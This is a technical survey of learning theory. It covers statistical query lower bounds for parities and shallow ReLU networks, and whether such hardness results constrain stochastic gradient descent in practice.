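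Smaller blocks would require fewer examples, but every extra block doubles the number of labels in each sum, which soon makes the sums useless. With the best block size, the method needs about 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and steps, which is only slightly better than exponential. It is still the standard method, and *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) builds on it and gives the same running time. According to Reyzin, most researchers believe that noisy parity has no efficient algorithm, and cryptographers have proposed public-key encryption schemes based on variants of it.

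Learners in Kearns's SQ model can cope with noise, but the method also showed that not every efficient learner that copes with noise can be turned into an efficient SQ learner. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman consider parities that depend only on the first log n · log log n of n bits. There are more than polynomially many of these, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn them. But their method can learn them in polynomial time, even with noise, because they depend on so few bits. Reyzin calls this class "admittedly artificial".

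### Counting uncorrelated functions

The parity proof uses little about parities except that there are many of them and they are uncorrelated. Blum, Furst and colleagues turned this into a general measure of difficulty, the statistical query dimension. For a given class of functions and input distribution, it is the largest d such that the class contains d functions that are pairwise nearly uncorrelated. They required every pair to have a correlation of at most 1/d³, but later papers allow 1/d. The class of all parities on n uniform bits has dimension 2ⁿ.

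Szörényi, in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*, gives a short proof that a learner with tolerance τ needs at least

(dτ² − 1)/2

queries to reach a correlation of τ with the target. Suppose that r of the d functions each have a correlation of at least τ with the query function h. The correlation of h with their sum is then at least rτ. But the functions are nearly uncorrelated, so the average square of their sum is at most r + r²/d, and its correlation with h cannot exceed the square root of this. It follows that r is at most d/(dτ² − 1). The same limit applies to functions with a correlation of −τ or below, so an answer of 0 rules out at most twice this number. With d = 10^12 and τ = 0.001, for example, the learner needs about 500,000 queries.

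Conversely, a small dimension makes weak learning possible. Suppose a largest set of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class has d members. The target must have a correlation of more than 1/d with at least one of them, or we could add it to the set. The learner can therefore ask for the target's correlation with each of the d functions, with a tolerance of 1/(3d), and use the one with the strongest correlation as its predictor. The computation is easy if the list of functions is available in advance. So the only obstacle to weak SQ learning on a known distribution is a lack of information, whereas the obstacle to learning from examples is the search.

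The dimension determines only whether a learner can do better than random guessing. Szörényi considers functions that are true whenever the first bit is 1 and otherwise equal a hidden parity of the remaining bits. Any two of them have a correlation of ½, so the dimension is tiny, and a learner that always answers "true" is right 75% of the time. But doing much better requires finding the parity. He therefore defines a second dimension for accurate learning, which counts functions whose pairwise correlations are nearly equal instead of nearly zero.

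### From parities to networks

A class that contains many parities is at least as hard to learn as those parities, because a learner for the whole class would also have to learn them. Blum, Furst and colleagues used this to show that no efficient SQ algorithm can even weakly learn DNF formulas or decision trees on n uniformly random bits. Small DNF formulas and decision trees can't compute parities of many bits, but they can compute a parity of log n bits by listing all of its roughly n input patterns. With 1,024 input bits, there are about 3 × 10^23 parities of ten bits, and a decision tree with 1,024 leaves can compute any one of them.

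Neural networks can compute parities of any number of bits at very little cost. A parity depends only on s, the number of ones in the hidden subset, and a neuron can add up those inputs by giving them a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The network then has to produce a zigzag that alternates between 1 and −1 as s increases. For a subset of three bits, three ReLU neurons are enough:

1 − 2σ(s) + 4σ(s − 1) − 4σ(s − 2)

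| s | σ(s) | σ(s − 1) | σ(s − 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Each further bit takes one more neuron, with output weights alternating between 4 and −4. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons can therefore compute every parity on n bits. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) states this as a theorem, and *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of construction to show that the weights can stay modest. The construction by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues needs about 3n/2 neurons, because it uses three separate neurons to detect each even value of s.

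The class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with n neurons has a statistical query (SQ) dimension of at least 2ⁿ on uniformly random bits, so no efficient SQ algorithm can learn it, even weakly. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion for gradient descent, which it models as an SQ algorithm. The n-neuron network is the target, and the learner may train a much larger one.

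Unlike Chen and colleagues' theorem for one hidden layer and uniform bits, this argument does not assume that learning with rounding is hard. But a learner designed to use elimination can easily learn the argument's hard networks.

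## Which small networks defeat gradient-type learners on Gaussian inputs?

Parities are functions of bits, and a ReLU network needs an extra layer to turn Gaussian inputs into bits. So theorists had to find other large families of nearly uncorrelated functions, starting with waves, to show that gradient descent fails on Gaussian inputs even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Waves and flat landscapes

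Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studied targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ has period 1 and v is an unknown vector. The cosine neuron is one of them, and its frequency is the length of v. Suppose the learner even knows that the target is a cosine, and trains cos(2πw·x) by adjusting w. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared error is very nearly

1 − exp(−2π²|w − v|²) − exp(−2π²|w + v|²)

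unless w or v is close to zero. The error is 0 at w = v and at w = −v. At a distance of ½ from these points it is already above 0.99, and at a distance of 1 it differs from 1 by about three parts in a billion. Shamir's two-dimensional example has no bad local minima, only a maximum at zero and the two solutions, but almost all of the landscape is flat. In 100 dimensions, if v has length 3, a random starting point of the same length is nearly perpendicular to v and about 4.2 away from it. The part of the error that depends on v is then about 10^(−154).

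The same happens if the learner trains a different predictor, which can be a network of any architecture. Let v have length 2r and a random direction, and let G² be the average squared length of the gradient of the predictor's output. Shamir proves that for Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the gradient of the squared error has a variance across targets of at most about G² · exp(−c · min(d, r²)), where c is a constant. This resembles the bound of G²/2ⁿ for parities. Shamir's bound also holds for mixtures of Gaussians, but it covers only methods that rely on this gradient.

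*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound for a wider range of statistical queries. Each target network computes a wave-shaped function of the sum of a hidden subset of the inputs. It forms the wave by adding the outputs of sigmoid neurons, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1. The inputs are drawn independently from any log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm), such as the Gaussian or the uniform distribution on an interval.

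Suppose two subsets overlap, but each has 2,500 inputs that the other lacks. Each input has variance 1, so the sum of those 2,500 has a standard deviation of 50. If the wave has a period of 4, that sum varies over many periods, so knowing all the shared inputs hardly helps to predict either wave's value. The two targets are therefore almost uncorrelated.

About s√n sigmoids of slope s, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to force a learner to make exponentially many queries in n. However, the theorem lets the oracle's answers be off by as much as an average over about s²n examples would be. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that, because this error is so large, the theorem does not rule out gradient descent with large batches. The theorem also applies only to queries whose value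 changes gradually with the label.

### Adding up sign patterns

Goel and colleagues found a family of networks that are exactly uncorrelated. Choose a set S of k of the n inputs, and call them x₁ to xₖ. The hidden layer has one neuron for each of the 2^k ways to give these inputs a plus or minus sign. Each neuron adds up the inputs with its own signs w₁ to wₖ, and its output weight is the product of those signs:

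f_S(x) = sum over all sign patterns of (w₁w₂…wₖ) · σ((w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)/√k)

For two inputs and ReLU neurons, this is

f_S(x) = σ((x₁ + x₂)/√2) − σ((x₁ − x₂)/√2) − σ((−x₁ + x₂)/√2) + σ((−x₁ − x₂)/√2)

Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = |t|, the four neurons combine into

f_S(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

The result is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise.

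| x₁ | x₂ | Size of x₁ + x₂ | Size of x₁ − x₂ | f_S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.41 |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 |

For every k and every activation, reversing the sign of one input in S reverses the sign of f_S, as in the first two rows. Reversing x₁ has the same effect as reversing w₁ in every pattern, which gives the same list of neurons but changes the sign of each product.

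Now take two different sets S and T of the same size, so that some input belongs to S but not to T. If we reverse the sign of that input, f_S changes sign and f_T stays the same, so their product changes sign. But Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, so the average of the product cannot change. The average therefore equals its own negative, so it is 0. The proof works for any input distribution that stays the same when we reverse the sign of any single input.

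With ReLU neurons, k must be even, because for odd k ≥ 3 the neurons cancel and f_S is zero everywhere. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the networks have 1,024 hidden neurons, and there are about 3 × 10^23 possible sets S. As with parities, each answer of 0 to a correlational query rules out only a few of these sets.

If k grows in proportion to log n, the networks have polynomial size. Goel and colleagues prove that in that case a CSQ learner with inverse-polynomial tolerance needs n^Θ(log n) queries. The values of f_S may shrink as k grows, but not so fast that predicting 0 becomes good enough. The bound covers training any polynomial-size network by gradient descent on squared loss, even a network much larger than the target.

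### Hiding a plane

Goel and colleagues' bound has an exponent proportional to log m for networks with m neurons. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound with an exponent proportional to m. Its targets depend on the input only through the input's projection onto a hidden two-dimensional plane.

The two-input function above can serve as a starting point. If p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, it equals |p| − |q|. Its four weight vectors point in four directions at right angles, and their output signs alternate around the circle. We can continue the pattern by spacing 2k weight vectors evenly around a circle. With eight neurons, the function is

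F = |u| + |v| − |p| − |q|

where u and v are coordinates along two perpendicular axes in the plane, and p and q are coordinates along the same axes turned by 45 degrees.

Rotating the plane by one step, here 45 degrees, swaps the positive and negative terms, so F changes sign. Around the circle, F therefore contains only waves with k, 3k, 5k and so on periods per turn, while a polynomial of degree below k contains only waves with fewer than k periods. This makes F uncorrelated with every such polynomial, so a learner that averages the label times any of these polynomials gets zero.

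To find F, the learner has to find the plane. Suppose that no unit vector in one plane has a projection longer than c onto another plane. Then the versions of F on these planes have a correlation of order c^k, because only terms of degree k or higher contribute. With c = 0.05 and 20 neurons, c^k is about 10^(−13). In high dimensions, random planes are nearly perpendicular, so exponentially many planes can have small projections onto one another.

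A CSQ learner in d dimensions therefore needs either a number of queries exponential in some power of d or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least proportional to k. Simulating a query with that tolerance takes d^Ω(k) examples. The bound holds even if the learner only has to reach some constant error. So if the number of neurons k grows with d, however slowly, no CSQ learner is efficient.

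### What squared labels reveal

Both theorems cover only CSQ learners, such as gradient descent on squared loss. General SQ learners are no more powerful than CSQ learners when labels are 1 or −1 and the input distribution is known. But with real-valued labels, SQ learners can also average y² or any other function of the label.

This makes the functions f_S easy to learn. Suppose the learner queries the average of y²xᵢ² for each input xᵢ. If xᵢ is not in S, it is independent of the label, and the answer is the average of y². If xᵢ is in S, the answer is larger by a factor of 1 + 2/k, because the label tends to be large when the inputs in S are large. When S contains two inputs, the average of y² is 2 − 4/π, or about 0.73, so the queries return about 1.45 for the two inputs in S and 0.73 for all the others.

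So the learner can find S with n queries, which determines the whole function, whereas a CSQ learner has to search through the possible sets. An inverse-polynomial tolerance is enough even when k is of order log n, and the learner can clip rare large values to keep the queries bounded. Unlike elimination for parities, this method works with noisy labels, because independent noise with mean zero adds the same amount to every answer.

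A similar method finds a hidden plane. The label can be large only if the input extends far along the plane, so inputs with large labels vary unusually much in those directions. The 2020 algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka uses this idea, and its running time grows only as a fixed power of d. This is compatible with the d^Ω(k) bound for CSQ algorithms because, as Chen and colleagues note, theirs is an SQ algorithm that uses more than correlational queries. The CSQ bounds are strong evidence that gradient descent on squared loss cannot learn these networks efficiently, but they give little reason to think that the networks are hard for other methods.

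### A query that identifies the target

Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, found an obstacle to proving similar bounds for all SQ learners. If any two functions in a finite class of real-valued functions differ at almost every input, then a single noise-free example (x, y) almost always identifies the target, since only one function in the class takes the value y at x.

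A statistical query can exploit this. The learner assigns every function in the class its own number, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. It then asks for the average of q(x, y), the number of the function that takes the value y at x. This average is exactly the target's number. With a tolerance of 0.01, the answer leaves about 2% of the candidates. The learner renumbers these and asks again, so about eight queries can pick out one function from a trillion.

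This trick doesn't make learning practical, because evaluating q requires searching the class. But SQ lower bounds count queries, not the work of evaluating them, so no such bound can hold for this kind of class. Parities avoid the problem because any two agree on half of all inputs.

One way around the obstacle is to restrict the queries or add randomness to the labels. Vempala and Wilmes consider correlational queries, queries that change only gradually with the label, and queries about labels with Gaussian noise. In each case they prove that learning certain polynomials of degree k on a sphere in n dimensions takes n^Ω(k) queries, unless the queries are extremely precise or sensitive to the label. Goel and colleagues instead compress the network's output to between −1 and 1, then replace it with a random label of 1 or −1 whose average is that output. Squaring these labels no longer helps,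 because every square is 1. With only two labels, general SQ learners again have no advantage over those limited to correlational queries, so the lower bound covers all SQ learners, including gradient descent with other losses.

Chen and colleagues prove hardness with both noise-free labels and unrestricted queries by adding a second hidden layer to the network. They use the method from their cryptographic proof to lift parities to Gaussian inputs. Two lifted networks give the same output whenever their parities agree on the signs of the input, so a single example cannot identify the target.

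An SQ learner for the lifted networks would also give one for parities. Each of its queries is for the average of some function of a Gaussian input and its label. We can turn this into a query about bits, without using any data, by averaging the function over random magnitudes for the coordinates, with the bits as their signs. The exponential lower bound for parities therefore carries over, apart from a small correction for rare inputs. The final bound is superpolynomial rather than exponential because the lifted networks are slightly larger than polynomial in size. Like the cryptographic theorem, it rules out only learners that reach an inverse-polynomial error.

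This was the first general SQ lower bound for noise-free ReLU networks of any depth on Gaussian inputs. Chen and colleagues call their version with parities "somewhat unconvincing" because Gaussian elimination can still learn these networks, so they give a second proof using functions from the learning-with-rounding problem. Those functions have been proven hard for SQ learners and are probably hard for all other learners too.

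### Shallow networks that can be learned efficiently

In the hard networks with one hidden layer, positive and negative output weights cancel. To see why this matters, consider the average of y(xxᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix. For a ReLU network without biases whose weight vectors wᵢ have length 1, this average is

(a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + a₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + aₖwₖwₖᵀ)/√(2π)

For the eight-neuron function F, the terms cancel and the matrix is zero. If all the output weights aᵢ are positive, the terms can't cancel, and the matrix determines every direction on which the network depends. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues use its leading eigenvectors to reduce the problem from d dimensions to k, and then search a fine grid of small networks. For error ε, this takes time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²), which is polynomial in d for up to roughly √(log d) neurons. Their algorithm needs only correlational queries,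 so networks with positive output weights are easier for CSQ learners than networks with mixed signs.

Whether a learner could handle positive weights in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε remained open for several years. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, give what they describe as the first such algorithm. It picks a random direction u and uses higher moments of the data to estimate a matrix proportional to

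a₁|w₁·u|^(2p) w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖ|wₖ·u|^(2p) wₖwₖᵀ

The power 2p amplifies small differences in alignment. If u is twice as well aligned with one weight vector as with any other, then p = 10 multiplies that vector's contribution relative to the others by about a million, and the leading eigenvector points almost along it. The algorithm repeats this for many choices of u to get a list of rough directions. It then refines them, discards the useless ones and finds the output weights by linear regression.

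When the output weights have mixed signs, the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka is efficient for a constant number of neurons, and the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues is efficient if the weight vectors are far enough from linearly dependent. The hard networks in this section have weight vectors that are far from independent. All the weight vectors of F lie in one plane, and f_S has 2^k weight vectors in only k dimensions.

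Linear independence helps much less if the inputs can have any distribution. Shamir considers learners whose predictions do not change when we apply an invertible linear map to all the inputs. Gradient descent has this property if we first whiten the data, transforming the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If such a learner could learn one fixed network on all distributions, it could also learn all networks with linearly independent weight vectors. This follows from the same change of variables as in Daniely and Vardi's proof for random weights. If random K-SAT is hard to refute, neither is possible for clipped sums of a growing number of ReLUs.

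Limits on the size of inputs and weights also make learning easier. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks if the inputs have length at most 1 and the weights are bounded, as Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. The waves of Song, Vempala and colleagues do not meet these conditions, because their sums of inputs range over many periods.

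Gradient descent can provably learn targets that resemble low-degree polynomials. Vempala and Wilmes take inputs from a sphere in n dimensions and train only the output weights of a network with one hidden layer of n^O(d) random neurons. They prove that gradient descent gets close to the error of the best polynomial of degree d, provided the target is even (f(−x) = f(x)) for ReLU neurons or odd (f(−x) = −f(x)) for sigmoids. This gives no useful guarantee for f_S or F until d reaches k, because both functions are uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree less than k.

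## Do these limits bind stochastic gradient descent as it is run?

SQ lower bounds apply to gradient descent if each gradient is an average over the whole input distribution, known only to limited accuracy. In practice, SGD averages over batches that may have only a few dozen examples, computes those averages to many digits, and often reuses examples. An engineer also trains on one particular target, whereas an SQ bound guarantees only that some target in a class is hard. Whether the bounds limit SGD in practice depends on these details.

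### Noise and large batches

To study gradient descent directly, Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, introduced a measure called cross-predictability. Suppose nature draws the target at random from some distribution over functions with values 1 and −1, and let F and F′ be two independent draws. The cross-predictability is

C = average over F and F′ of (average over x of F(x) · F′(x))²

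If C is tiny, knowing one function from the distribution usually doesn't help predict another. Two random parities on n bits are identical with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise uncorrelated, so C = 2⁻ⁿ. Abbe and Sandon doubt that C is this small for image labels. For example, the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue.

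Cross-predictability describes a typical target, whereas the SQ dimension counts uncorrelated functions even if they are rare. For example, suppose a class contains the 2ⁿ parities and about 2^(n²) easy functions, each equal to the first input bit on all but n inputs. Its SQ dimension is at least 2ⁿ, but a random member is almost always one of the easy functions, so the cross-predictability C is close to 1.

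Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, consider gradient descent that uses b fresh examples per step and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight. They prove that the trained network predicts a new label correctly with probability at most

½ + (J/s) · (1/b + C)^(1/4)

J is the total length of the steps that training would take if the labels were set by coin tosses. It is polynomial if the network size, the number of steps, the step size and the allowed range of the gradients are all polynomial. The bound holds for every architecture and all initial weights.

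With full gradients, the term 1/b disappears, and Abbe and Sandon get a sharper result for parities. For large n, noise with variance 2^(−n/10) is enough to keep every polynomial-size network within 2^(−n/10) of coin tossing for 2^(n/10) steps. Noise this small would be harmless if added to the labels instead, because a learner could round it away and run Gaussian elimination.

The general bound is weak for ordinary batch sizes. If J/s is 1,000, the batch needs about 10^20 examples before the bound limits accuracy to 51%. With b = 1, the bound allows any accuracy.

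### A network that runs Gaussian elimination

This is more than a weakness of the proof, because Abbe and Sandon also prove that SGD with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. For every algorithm that learns from polynomially many examples in polynomial time, some polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy when SGD trains it, and the network can be built without knowing the target.

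Part of the network is a circuit that carries out the algorithm's computations. Its neurons use an activation function that is constant for inputs above 3/2 or below −3/2, and they only receive inputs in those flat regions. The gradient with respect to their weights is therefore zero, and SGD never changes the circuit. Other weights serve as memory and store bits in their signs. The circuit controls which of these weights can affect the output. If the output is wrong, the step size is chosen so that SGD reverses the signs of exactly those weights. If the output is right, the gradient is zero and no weights change.

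To learn a parity, the network stores examples until it has enough for Gaussian elimination. For each new input x, it checks whether x is a sum modulo 2 of stored inputs. If so, it outputs the same sum of their labels. If not, it draws a random bit r as a guess at the label and outputs the opposite bit. If r is the correct label, the output is wrong, and the resulting SGD step writes x and r into memory. Otherwise, the output is right and the network stores nothing. The network therefore stores about half of the useful examples, and after roughly 2n examples it can predict every label.

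The construction tolerates inverse-polynomial noise in the weights, far more than the noise that defeats full gradient descent. But SGD must be able to store enough information at each step. Abbe and Sandon prove that it again fails on parities if each weight has only about log n bits and SGD changes far fewer than n/log n weights per step.

### Batch size and precision

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), Abbe, Kamath and colleagues extended this to larger batches. They clip each coordinate of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. What SGD can learn then depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ.

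| Batch size | What SGD can learn with a suitable network |
|---|---|
| Below 1/(8ρ) | Whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from examples |
| In between | At least whatever efficient SQ algorithms can learn; the exact power is unknown |
| Above about log(Tp)/ρ², for T steps and p weights | Only what SQ algorithms can learn |

If ρ is 2^(−10) (about 0.001), the first row covers batches of up to 127 examples. With a million steps and a billion weights, the last row starts at tens of millions of examples, even if we ignore an unspecified constant. If ρ is 2^(−24), roughly the precision of standard 32-bit arithmetic, the first row covers batches of up to about two million. So the batch sizes and precision that engineers use do not by themselves force SGD to act like an SQ algorithm. Furman and colleagues likewise note that SQ hardness applies to SGD with batches only under limits on precision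 and batch size.

The threshold 1/(8ρ) comes from the fact that an average over a small batch can reveal a single example. Here is a batch of four:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 101 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 |

Suppose the learner queries what fraction of the batch has label 1 and, for each of the three positions, what fraction has both label 1 and a 1 in that position. The true answers are ¼, 0, ¼ and ¼. The batch has four examples, so every true answer is a multiple of ¼, and the learner can recover it by rounding if the reported value is off by less than ⅛. It can then determine that exactly one example has label 1 and that its input is 011.

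If several examples meet the condition, the learner also fixes the value of another bit and tries again on the next batch. It chooses that value at random, in proportion to how often each value occurs, so the extracted examples follow the original distribution. Extracting m examples of n bits takes on the order of mn batches.

A gradient step can compute the answers to such questions. Let Φ(x) be 1 if the input x meets some condition and 0 otherwise, and let the network output w · Φ(x), with w starting at 0. The output is 0 for every input, so with squared loss only examples labelled 1 contribute to the gradient. One step of size 1 sets w to the fraction of the batch that has label 1 and meets the condition.

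The same method works when every step uses the whole training set. If the set has m examples and ρ is below 1/(8m), full-batch gradient descent can also imitate any learner that uses m examples. For a million examples, 23 bits of precision are enough.

The common claim that no neural network trained by SGD can learn parity is therefore false in general. It holds for every network if the batches are large enough for the precision. The exceptions, which need smaller batches or finer precision, are extremely contrived because the network already contains a complete learning program and SGD only writes data into its memory. Abbe and colleagues say their construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". The cryptographic theorems still apply to it, since SGD on a polynomial-size network is itself an efficient algorithm.

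### A second step on the same batch

Ordinary networks can also get past a bound, though only the weaker CSQ bound, by using the same examples twice. Theorists have studied this for Gaussian inputs x with d coordinates. The label y depends only on the projection z = w\*·x, possibly with some noise, where w\* is a hidden vector of length 1.

The analysis uses Hermite polynomials, which play the same role for Gaussian numbers as parities do for random bits. The first three are

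h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6

and any two of them are uncorrelated. The information exponent of a target is the smallest ℓ ≥ 1 for which the average of y · h_ℓ(z) is not zero. A random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with w\*, and the signal that a correlational query can pick up shrinks like this overlap to the power ℓ. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, summarise what follows for ℓ ≥ 2. SGD that uses each example once needs about d^(ℓ−1) examples, and efficient CSQ algorithms in general need about d^(ℓ/2). With ℓ = 3 and d = 1,000, these are about a million and 32,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

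Now take the target y = z³ − 3z, which is h₃ without its scaling factor, so its information exponent is 3. The average of yz is 0, but the average of y³z is

945 − 9·105 + 27·15 − 27·3 = 324

Averaging y³x would therefore give a learner a vector pointing along w\*. Two steps of gradient descent on the same batch can do this, but a correlational query can't, because it must multiply a function of x by y, not y³.

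Consider a single neuron with activation σ(u) = u + u³/6, whose slope is 1 + u²/2. We start from zero weights and use the loss −y · σ(w·x), so each gradient is purely correlational. The first step sets w to a multiple of the average of yx over the batch. When the neuron then sees example i again, its input is

w·xᵢ = c·yᵢ + gᵢ

The first term comes from the example's own contribution to w, and c depends on the step size. The second term comes from all the other examples and is almost independent of yᵢ. In the second step, example i therefore contributes

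yᵢ · (1 + ½(c·yᵢ + gᵢ)²) · xᵢ

Multiplying this out gives a term ½c²yᵢ³xᵢ, whose average along w\* is 162c². The other terms average to almost zero in that direction. On a fresh batch the weights would not depend on yᵢ, so c·yᵢ would be missing and the neuron would learn nothing useful about w\*.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proves that gradient descent can overcome the limit set by the information exponent with just two passes over the same batch, for a broad class of targets. The result also covers the limit set by the leap exponent, a similar measure for targets that depend on several projections of the input.

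Damian and colleagues show that the remaining limit depends on the generative exponent, the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of h_k(z) given the label y is nonzero for some y. Equivalently, it is the smallest information exponent we can get by applying a function to y. For z³ − 3z it is 1, because y³ correlates with z. They prove that efficient SQ algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples when k ≥ 2, and they give an efficient algorithm that needs no more than that.

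The two exponents can differ greatly. If the label y is z times independent standard Gaussian noise, its average given z is 0, so the information exponent is infinite. But the average of y² given z is z², so the generative exponent is only 2.

Some targets remain hard by both measures. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that the function z²·exp(−z²) has generative exponent 4, so efficient SQ algorithms need about d² examples, while an exhaustive search would need only about d. Damian and colleagues construct smooth targets with any generative exponent. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), very noisy labels can create large gaps between efficient algorithms and exhaustive search even for targets whose generative exponent looks favourable.

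Training for several epochs, or passes over the data, reuses every example, so the CSQ bounds don't reliably show what it can learn. Parity is still hard, because its label takes only two values, and replacing such a label with a function of it doesn't help.

### One fixed target

A learner could have any single target function built in, but standard training does not favour particular targets in this way. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, use this to go from showing that a class of functions is hard to learn to showing that a single function is hard to learn.

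When a fully connected network's initial weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, training does equally well on a target after we shuffle the input coordinates in the same way in every example. This is because we can shuffle the first-layer weights to match, and the new starting point is exactly as likely as the old one. So if training could efficiently learn one parity of 30 out of 60 bits, it could efficiently learn each of the 10^17 such parities. Noisy gradient descent cannot do that, so it cannot efficiently learn even one of them from this initialization.

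In general, let G be the group of transformations that leave training unaffected in this sense, such as permutations, sign flips or rotations of the input. Abbe and Boix-Adserà define the G-alignment of a target f as the largest possible value, over all functions h with average square 1, of

average over g in G of (average over x of f(g(x)) · h(x))²

If this is very small, no single function correlates with most of the transformed targets, and noisy gradient descent cannot learn f.

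A fully connected network can learn to predict a function of d bits better than the constant 0 exactly when the function has a noticeable correlation with a parity of either a constant number of bits or all but a constant number. One hidden layer is enough to learn every such function this well, so extra depth does not help with this task.

These results assume noise in the gradients, but symmetry also gives a hardness theorem for SGD with single examples and no limit on precision. The fixed target is the sum of d inputs, each 1 or −1, taken modulo 8. Training is unaffected by sign flips, so a network that learns this sum also learns the version in which a hidden set of inputs has its signs reversed. Write each input as 1 − 2aᵢ, with aᵢ equal to 0 or 1, and let cᵢ be 1 if input i is reversed and 0 if not. The new sum is

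d − 2(a₁ + … + a_d) − 2(c₁ + … + c_d) + 4(a₁c₁ + … + a_dc_d)

Modulo 8, the last term depends only on whether the number of ones among the hidden inputs is odd. The first two terms are known, and the third takes only four values modulo 8, so a parity is hidden in the label. If noisy parities are hard to learn, SGD on a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights cannot learn the sum modulo 8 from labels with Gaussian noise. Unlike Shamir's earlier theorem of this kind, this result does not require whitened data. It does not apply to the specially built networks of Abbe and Sandon, because their initial weights are not symmetric.

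### The parity of all the bits

Symmetry arguments don't show that the parity of all the bits is hard to learn. They need a large class of transformed targets, but shuffling the inputs leaves this parity unchanged, and flipping their signs can only multiply it by −1. Yet standard networks also fail to learn it in practice. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir prove a failure of this kind for any fixed parity of a sufficiently large set of bits.

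Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient descent with exact averages and Gaussian noise added at every step. The loss is minus the average of the output times the parity, so it is 0 for a useless network and −1 for a perfect one. With high probability, the loss stays within e^(−|S|/18) of 0 unless the number of steps or some other quantity is exponential in |S|, the number of bits in the parity. For the full parity of 1,000 bits, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and noise of standard deviation 0.001, the theorem implies that, with high probability, the loss stays within 10^(−24) of 0 for 200,000 steps. For a few dozen bits, its constants are too loose to give a useful guarantee.

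The proof depends on how strongly a parity correlates with a threshold function (1 when w·x > 0 and 0 otherwise), because this correlation determines the gradient of a ReLU neuron. If all the weights in w are equal, the correlation can be as large as about 1/√|S|. But for Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−|S|/4).

The squared correlation can be written as an average over two independent inputs x and x′. Averaging over w leaves the probability that w·x and w·x′ are both positive, which depends only on the angle between x and x′. This probability is a power series in x·x′/d. Multiplying by the two parities and averaging over x and x′ removes every term of degree less than |S|, and the remaining terms are exponentially small.

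The gradients are therefore much smaller than the noise almost everywhere, so the weights follow a random walk that is very unlikely to reach the rare regions with large gradients, such as the one around equal weights. The argument requires the distribution of the weights to stay nearly the same in every direction. This is why Shoshani and Shamir use the linear loss, and can prove a similar result for squared loss only for a single neuron. It is still unknown whether the result extends to squared loss with a full hidden layer, or to SGD.

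Whether these limits apply can depend on details such as the starting weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that noisy gradient descent can train a one-hidden-layer network with bump-shaped activations and whole-number initial weights to predict the full parity slightly better than chance.

### How wide must the network be?

A network may need many more neurons to find a target than to compute it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) connects the SQ dimension to the width of a one-hidden-layer network at the start of training. The paper measures effective width, roughly the number of independent directions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden neurons, so duplicate neurons add nothing.

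Suppose each coordinate of the gradient may be off by up to τ, and the learner leaves the hidden weights alone if every reported gradient is zero. For a class of nearly uncorrelated targets with SQ dimension Q on D inputs, the initial effective width must then be at least of order

Qτ²/D²

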